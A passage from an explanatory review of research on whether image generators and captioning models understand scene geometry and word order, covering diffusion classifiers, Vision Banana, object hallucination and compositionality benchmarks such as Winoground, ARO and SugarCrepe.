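and the same holds for the vertical position. The limit doesn't contain $P$. All parallel edges that recede from the camera, such as the top of a bookshelf, the edge of a rug and the join between wall and ceiling, must point to the same spot, called the vanishing point. Shadows obey a similar rule. Lines drawn from points on shadows through the corresponding points on the objects must meet at the light source, or at its position in the picture plane.

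Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether generated pictures differ from photographs in their geometry. They trained three classifiers to tell the two apart without giving them the pictures themselves. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and the third a map of how each part of the picture seemed oriented relative to the horizon. Most of the generated pictures came from Kandinsky 3, an open diffusion model, prompted with captions of the real photographs.

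To rule out clues from colour and texture, Sarkar and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and kept only the pictures it couldn't identify as real or generated. On these, the line classifier had an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes, and the orientation classifier had an AUC of 0.84 for outdoor scenes. Across all their tests, AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. Classifiers trained on pictures from Kandinsky also worked on those from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. For difficult indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, all three classifiers were right about 54% and all three were wrong about only 2%.

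These figures do not measure how often the generators make geometric errors, because a classifier can separate two sets of pictures by any consistent difference, including a harmless one. If a generator tends to show rooms straight on, or draws fewer small objects with shadows, a classifier could learn to detect that even if the geometry were correct. The results for DeepFloyd strengthen this doubt. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures did poorly on DeepFloyd's, and those trained on DeepFloyd's did poorly on other generators' pictures. A classifier that had learned to detect perspective errors should work on any generator that makes them.

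But real errors are part of the explanation. When Sarkar and colleagues mapped which areas most influenced the verdicts, they found people in the same street whose shadows fell in different directions, two chairs lit by different sources, and ceilings whose edges missed the vanishing point. They argue that generators don't fully turn their internal geometry into accurate pictures, and they think fixing this will take a change in design, not only more data.

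The two lines of evidence can be reconciled, because the depth that Chen and colleagues found is coarse. In the layers with 16 by 16 cells, one value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. That is enough to place a wall behind a bed, but perspective needs far more precision. If one end of a 100-pixel edge is 2 pixels out of place, the edge, when extended, misses a vanishing point 1,000 pixels away by about 20 pixels. The training loss hardly penalises this error, because a line that is off by 2 pixels changes very few numbers in the latent.

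Sarkar and colleagues describe pictures with these errors as visually compelling. A network can therefore satisfy people with only a rough model of the scene, so convincing pictures don't prove that it has an exact one.

### Newer generators

Chen et al. and El Banani et al. studied early versions of Stable Diffusion, which shrink the image grid in the middle of the network and then enlarge it again. Newer designs don't do this. According to *MMDiff* (2026), Flux keeps 1,024 image tokens of 3,072 numbers each through all its 57 blocks. Researchers can train the same probes on Flux, but they can't assume that depth will appear in corresponding layers or at the same stage of denoising.

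Some developers now build geometry into their systems explicitly. According to *MMDiff*, FantasyWorld adds a branch to a frozen video generator to estimate depth, the 3D positions of points and the camera's position. In another system, WVD, the generator itself is trained to output geometry along with colours. Such systems may well draw more consistent scenes, but they are weaker evidence in this debate, because finding depth inside a network trained to output it doesn't show that learning to make pictures was enough to produce it.

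Unlike training on single photographs, training on video rewards a network for keeping an object's shape consistent when the viewpoint changes, because a moving camera shows the object from several sides. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, the video diffusion models that did better on 3D probes also tended to be better at matching points across views.

Image generators still make geometric errors. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that recent models such as Stable Diffusion often draw parallel lines that don't converge correctly, especially in buildings, and offers a tool that lets users correct them. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether other models notice flaws in generated images, includes many scenes with partly hidden people, reflections, and bodies leaning on or touching things, because current generators often fail on these. The failures occur even when the prompts describe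 ordinary situations.

It is less clear how common such errors are in the best systems. *ControlVP* offers a fix for the errors it describes, so it may emphasize them, and *SalArt-VQA* uses scenes chosen for their difficulty. Neither shows how often OpenAI's or Google's latest generator gets a shadow wrong in an ordinary picture. Outsiders could find out by running Sarkar and colleagues' tests on these generators, since the tests need only the pictures.

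## Whether a generator can recognise what it can draw

Most people find it harder to draw a good horse than to recognise one, so it seems natural to assume that a system able to draw a rabbit chasing a tiger could also recognise that scene in someone else's picture. If this were true, a good picture would be strong evidence of understanding, because the system could link words and scenes in both directions.

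*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes the opposite hypothesis, that generative models, unlike people, may produce impressive things without a matching ability to understand them. In its experiments on language and images, the results varied by task but supported the hypothesis overall.

Bayes' rule implies that a perfect generator would also be a perfect recogniser. But a real generator only approximates $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image given a caption, and the approximation may be good only where drawing requires it. Drawing only requires the network to denoise the intermediate images that lead to its own pictures, but recognition requires it to handle any picture, including kinds it would never draw.

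### Turning a generator into a classifier

In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to choose captions for images without further training. Their method, the diffusion classifier, adds noise to an image, has the network predict that noise under each candidate caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest prediction error.

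The method follows from Bayes' rule. If the captions $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are equally likely beforehand, then

$$p(y_i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y_i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid y_j)}$$

so the best caption is the one that makes the image most probable. A diffusion model can't compute $p(x\mid y)$ exactly, because it would have to add up every denoising path that could lead to the image. It does provide a lower bound, which, apart from a small term that Li and colleagues drop, is

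$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\; C-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)\|^2\Big]$$

The squared error is the one from the training loss, and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. The constant $C$ is the same for every caption, so a smaller error means a higher bound. Li and colleagues set all the weights to 1, which gives the ordinary training loss, and estimate it from $N$ random noise draws:

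$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|\epsilon_j-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_j},t_j,y)\big\|^2$$

The result is a score rather than a true probability, because it comes from a bound and uses equal weights instead of the bound's weights. With a diffusion model trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, equal weights gave 79.1% recognition accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the bound's weights.

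Take a photograph of a dog chasing a cat and two captions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Noise level | Error with "a dog chasing a cat" | Error with "a cat chasing a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Medium | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| High | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Average | 48.0 | 48.2 |

The classifier picks the first caption because 48.0 is less than 48.2. The errors are smallest at high noise because the input is then almost pure noise, which the network can nearly copy. At low noise, the picture is so clear that the caption makes no difference.

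The gap of 0.2 is tiny compared with the errors themselves. If each caption were tested with different random noise, chance differences in the noise could easily outweigh the gap. Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise for every caption. In a test on a photograph of a dog, the errors varied greatly from one noise draw to another, but the difference between two captions' errors varied much less.

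A network that ignored word order would have the same error for these two captions, so reliable success on such pairs would show that word order affects how the network denoises. The test also avoids the many possible causes of a wrong picture, because the network doesn't have to draw one.

The method is slow. Choosing among 37 breeds of cat and dog took 18 seconds per photograph, and choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories took about 1,000 seconds. Stable Diffusion 2.0 classified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 58.2% for an early CLIP model and 76.8% for OpenCLIP. Only 3.4% of those photographs would have passed the filters for resolution, attractiveness and decency that Stable Diffusion's developers applied to its training images, so most of the test images were of a kind that was rare in its training data.

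### Winoground's paired captions

Winoground, the word-order test on which CLIP had done poorly, has 400 examples. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug".

An example counts towards the text score only if the model picks the right caption for both images. With $s(y,x)$ as the score for caption $y$ and image $x$, both of these must hold:

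$$s(y_0,x_0)>s(y_1,x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(y_1,x_1)>s(y_0,x_1)$$

Random guessing therefore scores 25%. A model that ignores the images and uses only its text prior, always choosing the more natural sentence, scores zero.

The table gives text scores from Li and colleagues. Its rows distinguish the kinds of words that change places. People scored 89.5% overall.

| Words that change places | CLIP | OpenCLIP | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
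|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases, as in the mug and the grass | 27.0 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs | 25.8 | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Both kinds | 57.7 | 57.7 | 80.8 |
| All examples | 28.2 | 33.0 | 38.5 |

Stable Diffusion did best in every row. If a model's two choices in an example were independent, a text score of 38.5% would mean it got each choice right 62% of the time, compared with 95% for people. So Stable Diffusion has some of the ability that Winoground tests, but far less than people.

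Li and colleagues' labels for the first two rows, "object" and "relation", are easy to misread. Reversing "a tiger chasing a rabbit" swaps two nouns, so it would belong in the first row, where Stable Diffusion did fairly well. The second row contains pairs such as "a person sits and a dog stands" and "a person stands and a dog sits". The overall averages imply that nearly 60% of the examples, or roughly 230, are in this row. Random guessing on that many would score 29% or more about one time in twelve, so Stable Diffusion's 29.2% is weak evidence of any ability. The 80.8% in the third row comes from fewer than 30 examples.

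Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses the same text encoder as the OpenCLIP model in the table, so Li and colleagues conclude that its higher score comes from connecting words and images better, not from processing the sentence better. This fits Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that CLIP's text vectors contain information that CLIP's own matching score doesn't use. But the comparison doesn't isolate the denoising network's contribution, because that network also receives a vector for every word-piece, while OpenCLIP's score uses only one per caption.

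### Choosing the picture instead of the caption

The test can also be reversed by giving the model one caption and several images. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2023) found that the plain diffusion classifier was close to guessing on most tests in this setup. It got 0.25% on Winoground's image score, which requires choosing the right image for both captions, compared with 25% for guessing.

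A score that far below chance has a simple cause. Some images are easier to denoise than others whatever the caption, so the classifier picks the same image for both captions and gets one of them wrong. The remedy is to subtract the error that the network makes without any caption:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2\Big]$$

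Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the caption is "a dog chasing a cat". The correct image shows a dog chasing a cat on a busy street, and its error is 48.0 with the caption and 48.5 without it. The wrong image shows a cat chasing a dog across plain snow, and its errors are 39.1 and 39.2. The plain classifier picks the snow scene because its error with the caption is lower. The corrected classifier picks the street scene because the caption reduces the error by 0.5 there and by only 0.1 for the snow. The correction replaces $p(x\mid y)$ with $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(y\mid x)$, the quantity that a captioner estimates.

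Krojer and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with two contrastive models on seven sets of tests. The table shows results for the sets most relevant to sentence structure, with the correction applied where the task is to choose an image.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | OpenCLIP | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes (CLEVR) | 50 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Winoground, choosing captions | 25 | 26.3 | 30.25 | 37.5 |
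| Attributes in photographs (ARO) | 50 | 62.7 | 59.2 | 62.9 |
| Relations in photographs (ARO) | 50 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Images that differ in the verb (SVO) | 50 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| Winoground, choosing images | 25 | 13.8 | 11.25 | 10.2 |

The relations test uses captions like "the man is wearing the shirt" and "the shirt is wearing the man". Stable Diffusion was right exactly half the time, so its advantage on Winoground's noun swaps doesn't carry over to reversed roles in general. On Winoground's image score, all three models did worse than guessing, which suggests they tended to pick the same image for both captions.

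Krojer and colleagues expected Stable Diffusion to solve different examples than contrastive models do, because it was trained on a different task. They found no evidence of this on the three datasets they checked, and perhaps signs of the opposite. They suspect that Stable Diffusion's frozen CLIP text encoder strongly influences what it can recognise.

They also trained Stable Diffusion on captioned photographs, with wrong captions and similar-looking wrong images as negative examples. Its recognition improved on most tests. On 105 complex prompts, people judged the new model's pictures closer to the text almost twice as often as the original's. Recognition and drawing improved together, as we would expect if they use some of the same internal states. But much of the improvement probably came from better training data, because the pictures were only slightly better than those of a model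 trained on the same photographs without negative examples.

However, Stable Diffusion XL scored below version 2.1 on all but three subtasks and below version 1.5 on most, even though it is larger and its developers reported that it was a better generator. Krojer and colleagues ruled out a bug in their code but could not explain the lower scores.

### A better generator that recognised less

In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-medium on 33 tasks from ten existing datasets, covering objects, attributes, positions and counting. Version 3-medium is by far the best of the three at drawing what a prompt describes, but it averaged 39% at recognition, while the earlier versions reached 43%.

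The average hides differences between tasks. SD3-m recognised positions better than any other model, including the CLIP models, but CLIP usually did better than all the diffusion models on objects and counting. The wider set of tests supports only part of the earlier claim that diffusion models are better than CLIP at using sentence structure.

To find out why SD3-m did badly, Jeong and colleagues tested each model on pictures the models had drawn. They took the prompts from GenEval, made four pictures per prompt with each model, and had three people check every picture. The table shows how many pictures all three approved.

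| What the prompt specified | Pictures per model | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD3-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 320 | 271 | 271 | 314 |
| Two objects | 396 | 105 | 129 | 306 |
| The colour of one object | 376 | 219 | 263 | 314 |
| The colours of two objects | 400 | 18 | 36 | 252 |
| The position of one object relative to another | 400 | 6 | 19 | 113 |
| The number of objects | 320 | 98 | 111 | 230 |

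The classifier then had to find the original prompt among altered ones. For a picture of a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, the wrong choices put the meter to the right of the bear, above it or below it.

Each model did well on its own correct pictures, and the better a model was at drawing something, the better it tended to be at recognising it (correlation 0.77). This reverses the result on the existing datasets, where the best generator had the lowest average score.

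A generator makes a picture by denoising under a particular prompt. When the model is later tested on that picture, the same prompt may give a low error even if the picture doesn't show what the prompt describes. The classifier would then be detecting which prompt produced the picture instead of recognising its content. Jeong and colleagues checked this by including the failed pictures. Accuracy fell, so the classifier wasn't simply finding the prompt behind each picture, but the model's familiarity with its own pictures may still have helped somewhat.

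Selecting only the correct pictures also limits the conclusion. Just 6 of SD 1.5's 400 position pictures passed, so each one changes its score on that task by 17 percentage points. Because the main test leaves out the failures, it measures whether a model recognises a relation in the pictures where it drew that relation correctly. Even SD3-m drew the right relation in only 28% of its pictures.

### Other models' pictures

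Accuracy fell when the models had to recognise one another's pictures, and SD3-m's fell most. It lost up to 38 percentage points on pictures of two objects and between 33 and 40 on colours and positions. SD3-m tends to draw large, well-centred objects with a glossy finish, and Jeong and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the other models' pictures looking different. The figures for positions are less certain than the others. If this comparison used only the approved pictures, as most of the analysis did, SD3-m's position score on other models' pictures is based on 25 pictures.

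Part of the loss came from how the classifier combines noise levels. Jeong and colleagues illustrated this by adding different amounts of noise to another model's picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear, then letting SD3-m denoise it with a right or a wrong caption. With little noise, the result was nearly the same under both captions. With a lot of noise, SD3-m replaced the picture with a new one. The results were useful for comparing captions only at intermediate noise levels, where SD3-m made changes that matched the caption and kept the rest of the picture.

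Averaging over all levels can hide a correct judgement in the middle range. In the invented example of the dog and the cat, the right caption led by 0.5 at the medium level. If the wrong caption had led by 0.7 at the low level, it would have had the better average.

Jeong and colleagues therefore learned a weight for each noise level, using 5% of a dataset's labelled examples for training and another 5% for validation. SD3-m's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% at matching attributes to rendered shapes, and from 30% to 42% on a test of spatial relations in photographs. With the new weights, SD3-m did better than both older versions, which gained little from reweighting.

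The weights only determine how much each noise level counts. They can't add information about what a red cube looks like, so the network's errors must already have differed between right and wrong captions. Similarly, Koishigarina and colleagues recovered colour information from CLIP with a single matrix. But 42% on spatial relations is still low, so the weighting of noise levels explains only part of the failure.

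These results make the generative AI paradox look less general. According to Jeong and colleagues, the image experiments in *The Generative AI Paradox* used one model, such as Midjourney, to make images and another, such as CLIP, to recognise them. That comparison shows that the best generators of 2023 were ahead of that year's recognition models, but not that a generator fails to recognise what it draws. When Jeong and colleagues used the same network for both tasks, its ability to recognise its own pictures rose with its ability to generate them.

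A defender of the paradox could reply that a person who recognised "left of" only in their own drawings wouldn't really understand it. This is a fair objection to the tests on a model's own pictures, but a weaker one to SD3-m's 98% score on rendered shapes, because SD3-m did not make those images. It did, however, need labelled examples to reach that score.

### Vision Banana

A diffusion classifier can only choose among captions that somebody supplies. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google had an image generator draw its answers instead. They continued training Nano Banana Pro on its usual data mixed with a small proportion of computer vision examples, and called the resulting model Vision Banana.

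If a user asks Vision Banana to mark the skateboard in pure yellow, it produces a picture in which the skateboard is yellow, and a program reads off the yellow pixels. For depth, every distance has its own colour. The encoding first converts a distance $d$, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(d)=1-\frac{1}{(1+d/10)^2}$$

A point 10 metres away gets the number 0.75 and a point 100 metres away gets 0.99, so nearby distances take up most of the scale. The number determines a position on a path of colours from black to white. Since each step is reversible, a program can turn the colours in the finished picture back into metres.

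The standard measure of depth accuracy is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Averaged over four datasets, Vision Banana scored 0.929 and Depth Anything 3, a specialised depth model, scored 0.918. Depth Anything 3 was better on two of the four, and Vision Banana's lead comes mostly from one set of indoor scenes, where it scored 0.917 and Depth Anything 3 scored 0.838. On a set of driving scenes outside this comparison, Vision Banana scored 0.643 and another specialised model scored 0.840.

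The overall result is still impressive, because Vision Banana received no information about the camera and all the depth data added in tuning came from computer-rendered scenes. Estimating distance in metres from one photograph requires some knowledge of how large things usually are. The probes in Stable Diffusion could not show that knowledge because they were trained on relative depth.

For segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to what, Gabeur and colleagues used street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. The score for each category is the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$,

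$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

averaged over 19 categories such as road, person and sky. Vision Banana scored 69.9% and SAM 3, Meta's general segmentation model, scored 65.2%. A model trained on Cityscapes itself scored 84.2%. So Vision Banana is ahead of other models that had not trained on this dataset, but well behind one that had.

Two more of the segmentation results relied on a separate Gemini model. On a test whose questions require reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro first turned each question into a description of the object to mark. Vision Banana then scored 79.3%, and SAM 3 scored 77.0% with the same help from Gemini. The comparison is fair to SAM 3, but Gemini did the reasoning in both cases.

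In the other test, a system has to outline every example of a named object, and in most cases the object isn't in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decided whether the object was there, and Vision Banana outlined it. Together they scored 47.5, nearly twice the 24.6 of the next best model that had not been trained on the dataset. Much of this lead came from Gemini's decisions. When only pictures containing the object were counted, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and another model, DINO-X, scored 55.2.

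### What the tuning added

Gabeur and colleagues argue that Nano Banana Pro already had the internal representations needed for these tasks, and that the tuning mainly taught it to format the answers. Their best evidence is that the tuning was light and hardly changed how well the model draws. In human comparisons with Nano Banana Pro, the tuned model, Vision Banana, won 53.5% of the time at generating images and 47.8% at editing them.

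But a small proportion of a huge training set can still be many examples, and these had labels. Other Google models had marked the objects in photographs from the web, and rendering programs had supplied exact depth and surface directions. Vision Banana may have learned part of its skill from these labels.

Google has not disclosed Nano Banana Pro's training data, which may have included depth maps, segmentation maps or questions about images. If Nano Banana Pro shares weights or training data with Google's main Gemini language model, some of Vision Banana's understanding may come from learning to interpret images instead of learning to draw them.

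Vision Banana can both draw and recognise images at a high level, which would be surprising under the strongest reading of the paradox. To show that learning to draw produced the recognition, researchers would need to compare it with a network of the same size and design that was tuned on the same labelled examples but had never learned to generate images.

### Training to draw before training to answer

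*Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It uses three versions of BAGEL, an openly available unified multimodal model: the original, one trained for a further 6,000 steps to generate depth maps, and one trained for a further 6,000 steps to draw a scene from a new camera position. The researchers then gave all three the same training in answering questions about space, which involved no image generation.

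The extra training in image generation gave no reliable benefit. The table shows how many percentage points each version scored above or below the original model.

| Test | Depth maps first | New views first |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and distance in photographs (CV-Bench-3D) | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Which of two points is nearer (DA-2K) | −2.61 | −3.38 |
| Camera movement (MMSI) | −2.70 | −6.76 |
| Space across several views (MindCube) | +0.87 | +2.02 |

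The camera test had only 74 questions, so its largest difference amounts to five answers. Differences this small count against the idea that drawing practice automatically improves understanding, but they don't show that the practice does harm.

Yang and colleagues got better results when they trained a model to draw and answer at the same time. Compared with answering practice alone, practice with depth maps raised the score by 2.08 on a version of the test with two points, and practice with new views raised it by 2.21 on MindCube. Depth practice lowered the score for camera movement, so the benefit seems to depend on how closely the drawing task resembles the questions. Yang and colleagues caution that the two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't prove that the training has to be simultaneous.

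Both experiments test the effect of extra training in drawing geometry. They don't test whether learning to generate images helps at all, because the original BAGEL had already learned to do so. They also require more transfer than Vision Banana does, because Vision Banana answers by drawing, whereas BAGEL has separate sets of weights for understanding and generation, and what it learns in one has to become useful in the other.

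Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how incomplete this transfer can be. They trained a version of BAGEL that could either answer a question directly or first draw a depth map and measure distances on it. One test had 800 questions about which object is nearer, half of them chosen so that simple clues from the flat picture give the wrong answer. They counted a question as right only if the model's answer stayed correct when the options changed places. The model got 75.4% right when it answered directly and 91.3% when it always drew the map first. On the test with two points, its score rose from 71.7% to 94.9%.

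The same model could draw the depth of a scene accurately enough to answer questions that it got wrong without the drawing. When it answered without drawing, it lacked the depth information or at least didn't use it. Much of the rest of its success came from the measuring procedure, since Depth Anything 3 scored 90.9% on the 800 questions using the same procedure and no language model.

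## What captioning systems must know about an image

Writing a caption is harder than choosing one from a list, because the captioner has to find the words itself. This suggests a counterpart to the argument that following a prompt requires representing the scene. To write "a tiger is chasing a rabbit" under a photograph, a captioner would have to recognise both animals, work out which one is chasing the other, and put the two nouns in the right places in a sentence. A system that could do this for any photograph would seem to know what is in the scene and how its parts relate.

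This argument has a weakness that the one about prompts doesn't, because a caption can be vague. "Two animals in a field" is true whichever animal is chasing the other. Most photographs are also predictable. When a tiger and a rabbit are in a chase, the tiger is almost always the one chasing, so a captioner that detected the two animals and wrote "a tiger chasing a rabbit" would rarely be wrong.

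### Borrowed captions

Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, tested how far a system could get by copying its captions. Their system had 82,783 photographs from MS-COCO, each with five captions written by people. For a new photograph, it found the most similar ones in the collection, typically between 50 and 200, pooled their captions, and picked the one that had most in common with the others:

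$$c^*=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \max_{M\subset C}\ \sum_{c'\in M}\mathrm{Sim}(c,c')$$

$C$ is the pool of captions, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how many short word sequences two captions share. $M$ is a fixed-size subset of the pool, used so that a few odd captions don't lower a good caption's score.

This rule favours safe captions, because "a red car" describes a red car better than "a car" does, but describes a blue car worse. The system therefore mentions the colour only if many of the similar photographs share it.

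BLEU automatically measures caption quality by counting the sequences of one to four words that a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same photograph. Copying a random caption from the most similar photograph scores only 11.2, according to *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015). Devlin and colleagues' system, which copied a caption chosen from those of 90 similar photographs, scored 26.0, slightly above the 25.7 of a system that composed its own sentences. On the official MS-COCO test, a version of the copying system scored 27.9, while human-written captions scored 21.7.

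A measure that ranks copied sentences above people's own descriptions is a poor test of whether a captioning system knows what it is describing. Human judges, however, rated 34.0% of the captions from the system that composed its own as at least as good as a person's, compared with 27.6% of the copied captions. The system that composed its own captions also had the higher BLEU score on photographs unlike those in the collection, where copying is least useful.

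To score well, the copying system must recognise roughly what kind of thing a photograph shows, but it doesn't need to know how the parts are arranged or how to put a sentence together. When Devlin and colleagues measured the similarity between images by contours and textures alone, the BLEU score fell to 9.0. The better results came from a network that had learned to recognise objects and then to predict common caption words.

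### Objects that are not in the picture

Captioners that compose their own sentences make a revealing kind of mistake. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted how often captions name something that isn't there. Their measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

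CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object. It counts an object as present in a photograph if the labels or any of the human captions mention it, because people leave out many objects and the labels leave out others, such as coffee tables.

Depending on the captioner, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an object that wasn't in the image. For nearly all the captioners, the most common was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "on top". Other absent objects also suited the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach. On average, the absent object was the sixth word in a caption of about nine words, late in the sentence, where we would expect the text prior to have the most influence.

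Rohrbach and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the mistakes with the predictions of two other models. One used the photograph to estimate the probability $P(w\mid I)$ that object $w$ was in it. The other used only the preceding words to rank possible next words. In one example, a captioner wrongly described a plate of broccoli "and a fork". The image model's top predictions didn't include a fork, but "fork" was the text model's first choice. Captioners that invented more objects made mistakes closer to the text model's predictions, while those that invented fewer made mistakes closer to the image model's.

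The same comparison during training showed that one captioner's mistakes first resembled the text model's and later resembled the image model's. The captioner seems to have learned to write fluently before it learned to use the image.

A captioner also names more absent objects when its decoder has poor access to the image, because it fills in whatever words usually come next. Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of one captioner step by step. The complete version named an absent object in 10.8% of captions. Removing its attention mechanism raised the figure to 14.2%, and also replacing its map of features at different places in the image with a single ready-made summary raised it to 25.7%.

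Training a captioner to score well on an automatic measure can make it mention absent objects more often. CIDEr is a measure like BLEU that gives more weight to rare phrases. When one captioner was trained directly to raise its CIDEr score, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions mentioning an object not in the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Guessing a likely object can raise the score if the guess is right often enough.

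### Does word order matter?

CHAIR checks objects but not relations, so a caption that says the rabbit is chasing the tiger passes. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a large test of relations, attributes and word order called ARO. Krojer and colleagues later used two of its parts on Stable Diffusion. It has more than 50,000 cases, and in each one a model has to pick the right caption for a photograph:

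- Relations: "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing gets 50%.
- Attributes: "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing gets 50%.
- Order, in two sets taken from MS-COCO and another photograph collection, Flickr30k: the original caption or one of four scrambled versions. Guessing gets 20%.

CLIP scored 63% on relations, 62% on attributes, and 46% and 59% on the two order sets. These scores are above chance but low for a test in which many of the wrong answers are ungrammatical. BLIP, which is also trained to write captions, did much better on attributes (88%) but gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

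Yuksekgonul and colleagues blamed contrastive training, since matching captions to images rarely requires attention to word order. To check this, they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and had the models match captions to photographs again. Most models did nearly as well as before, and did so again when the researchers cut each photograph into nine pieces and rearranged them.

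To fix this, they added captions with swapped words to each training batch as wrong answers. The resulting version of CLIP, called NegCLIP, improved to 81% on relations, 71% on attributes, and 86% and 91% on the order sets. This small change in training seemed to have taught CLIP to use word order.

### A captioner with no image

Captioners should do well on ARO without special training, because their loss depends on the word at every position. Tschannen and colleagues tested theirs by computing the probability of each caption given the photograph and picking the most probable one. They also tested a contrastive model trained on the same data with about the same amount of computing. For comparison, they trained a "blind" decoder, which receives no image and so is only a language model for captions.

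| Model | Relations | Attributes | Order (Flickr30k) | Order (MS-COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Matched contrastive model | 39.7 | 53.2 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| Captioner | 86.6 | 88.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Blind decoder | 86.2 | 83.7 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

The blind decoder in the last row got almost the same scores without seeing the image, so these results are not strong evidence that captioning teaches a network about the arrangement of a scene. A sentence that says grass is eating a horse, or one with its words scrambled, is an unlikely caption for any photograph, so a model can usually reject it without using the image.

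Bayes' rule shows why the captioner's score and the contrastive model's are hard to compare. For an image $x$ and a caption $y$,

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(y)+\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}$$

The first term on the right is the text prior. The second measures how much better the image fits this caption than it fits captions in general. A captioner's score contains both terms, while a perfectly trained contrastive model's score would contain only the second, up to a constant.

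Suppose the text prior gives $-14$ to "the horse is eating the grass" and $-22$ to "the grass is eating the horse". If the captioner misreads the photograph and the second term favours the wrong sentence by 3, the captioner will still pick the right one by a margin of 5, whereas the contrastive model would pick the wrong one.

ARO therefore measures a captioner's text prior. Because the blind decoder also succeeds, a high score doesn't prove that the captioner uses images, though it may still do so. A fairer score would subtract the blind decoder's $\log p(y)$ from the captioner's $\log p(y\mid x)$, leaving only the second term. Krojer and colleagues corrected the diffusion classifier similarly by subtracting the error without a caption.

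The differences between the two rows are small, but they show that seeing the image helped more with attributes than with relations. It reduced the error rate on attributes by about a third, from the blind decoder's 16.3% to 11.1%, but on relations only from 13.8% to 13.4%. The blind decoder makes errors when the usual sentence is the wrong one, so the image should help most in those cases. Some of them may be ambiguous, and the image may have corrected some answers while spoiling others. But the result gives no sign that this captioner could see who was doing what to whom.

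### Removing the shortcuts

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that other benchmarks had the same problem as ARO. It compared two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, with 17 versions of CLIP on ten existing tasks. The text-only models scored higher on nine of them.

SugarCrepe, the replacement benchmark, has 7,512 cases based on MS-COCO photographs. ChatGPT was instructed to write incorrect captions that were still sensible and grammatical. An older method would turn "a woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" into a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT's version has an elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman, which is unusual but possible. People then removed any of these captions that happened to be true of the photograph.

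In the last step, Hsieh and colleagues balanced the remaining caption pairs. For each pair, they computed how much higher the right caption scored than the wrong one on plausibility, $g_1$, and on grammar, $g_2$. They placed the pairs on a grid by these two numbers and discarded pairs until every cell contained as many as its mirror image at $(-g_1,-g_2)$. The right caption is then equally likely to be the more or the less plausible of the two, and the two text-only models score between 49% and 50%.

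NegCLIP's gains were smaller on SugarCrepe. Fine-tuning CLIP on MS-COCO without swapped captions gave 68.8% on old-style swaps and 70.8% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Adding swapped captions to the training, as NegCLIP does, raised the first score to 94.5% but the second only to 76.2%, because the model had mostly learned to spot unnatural sentences.

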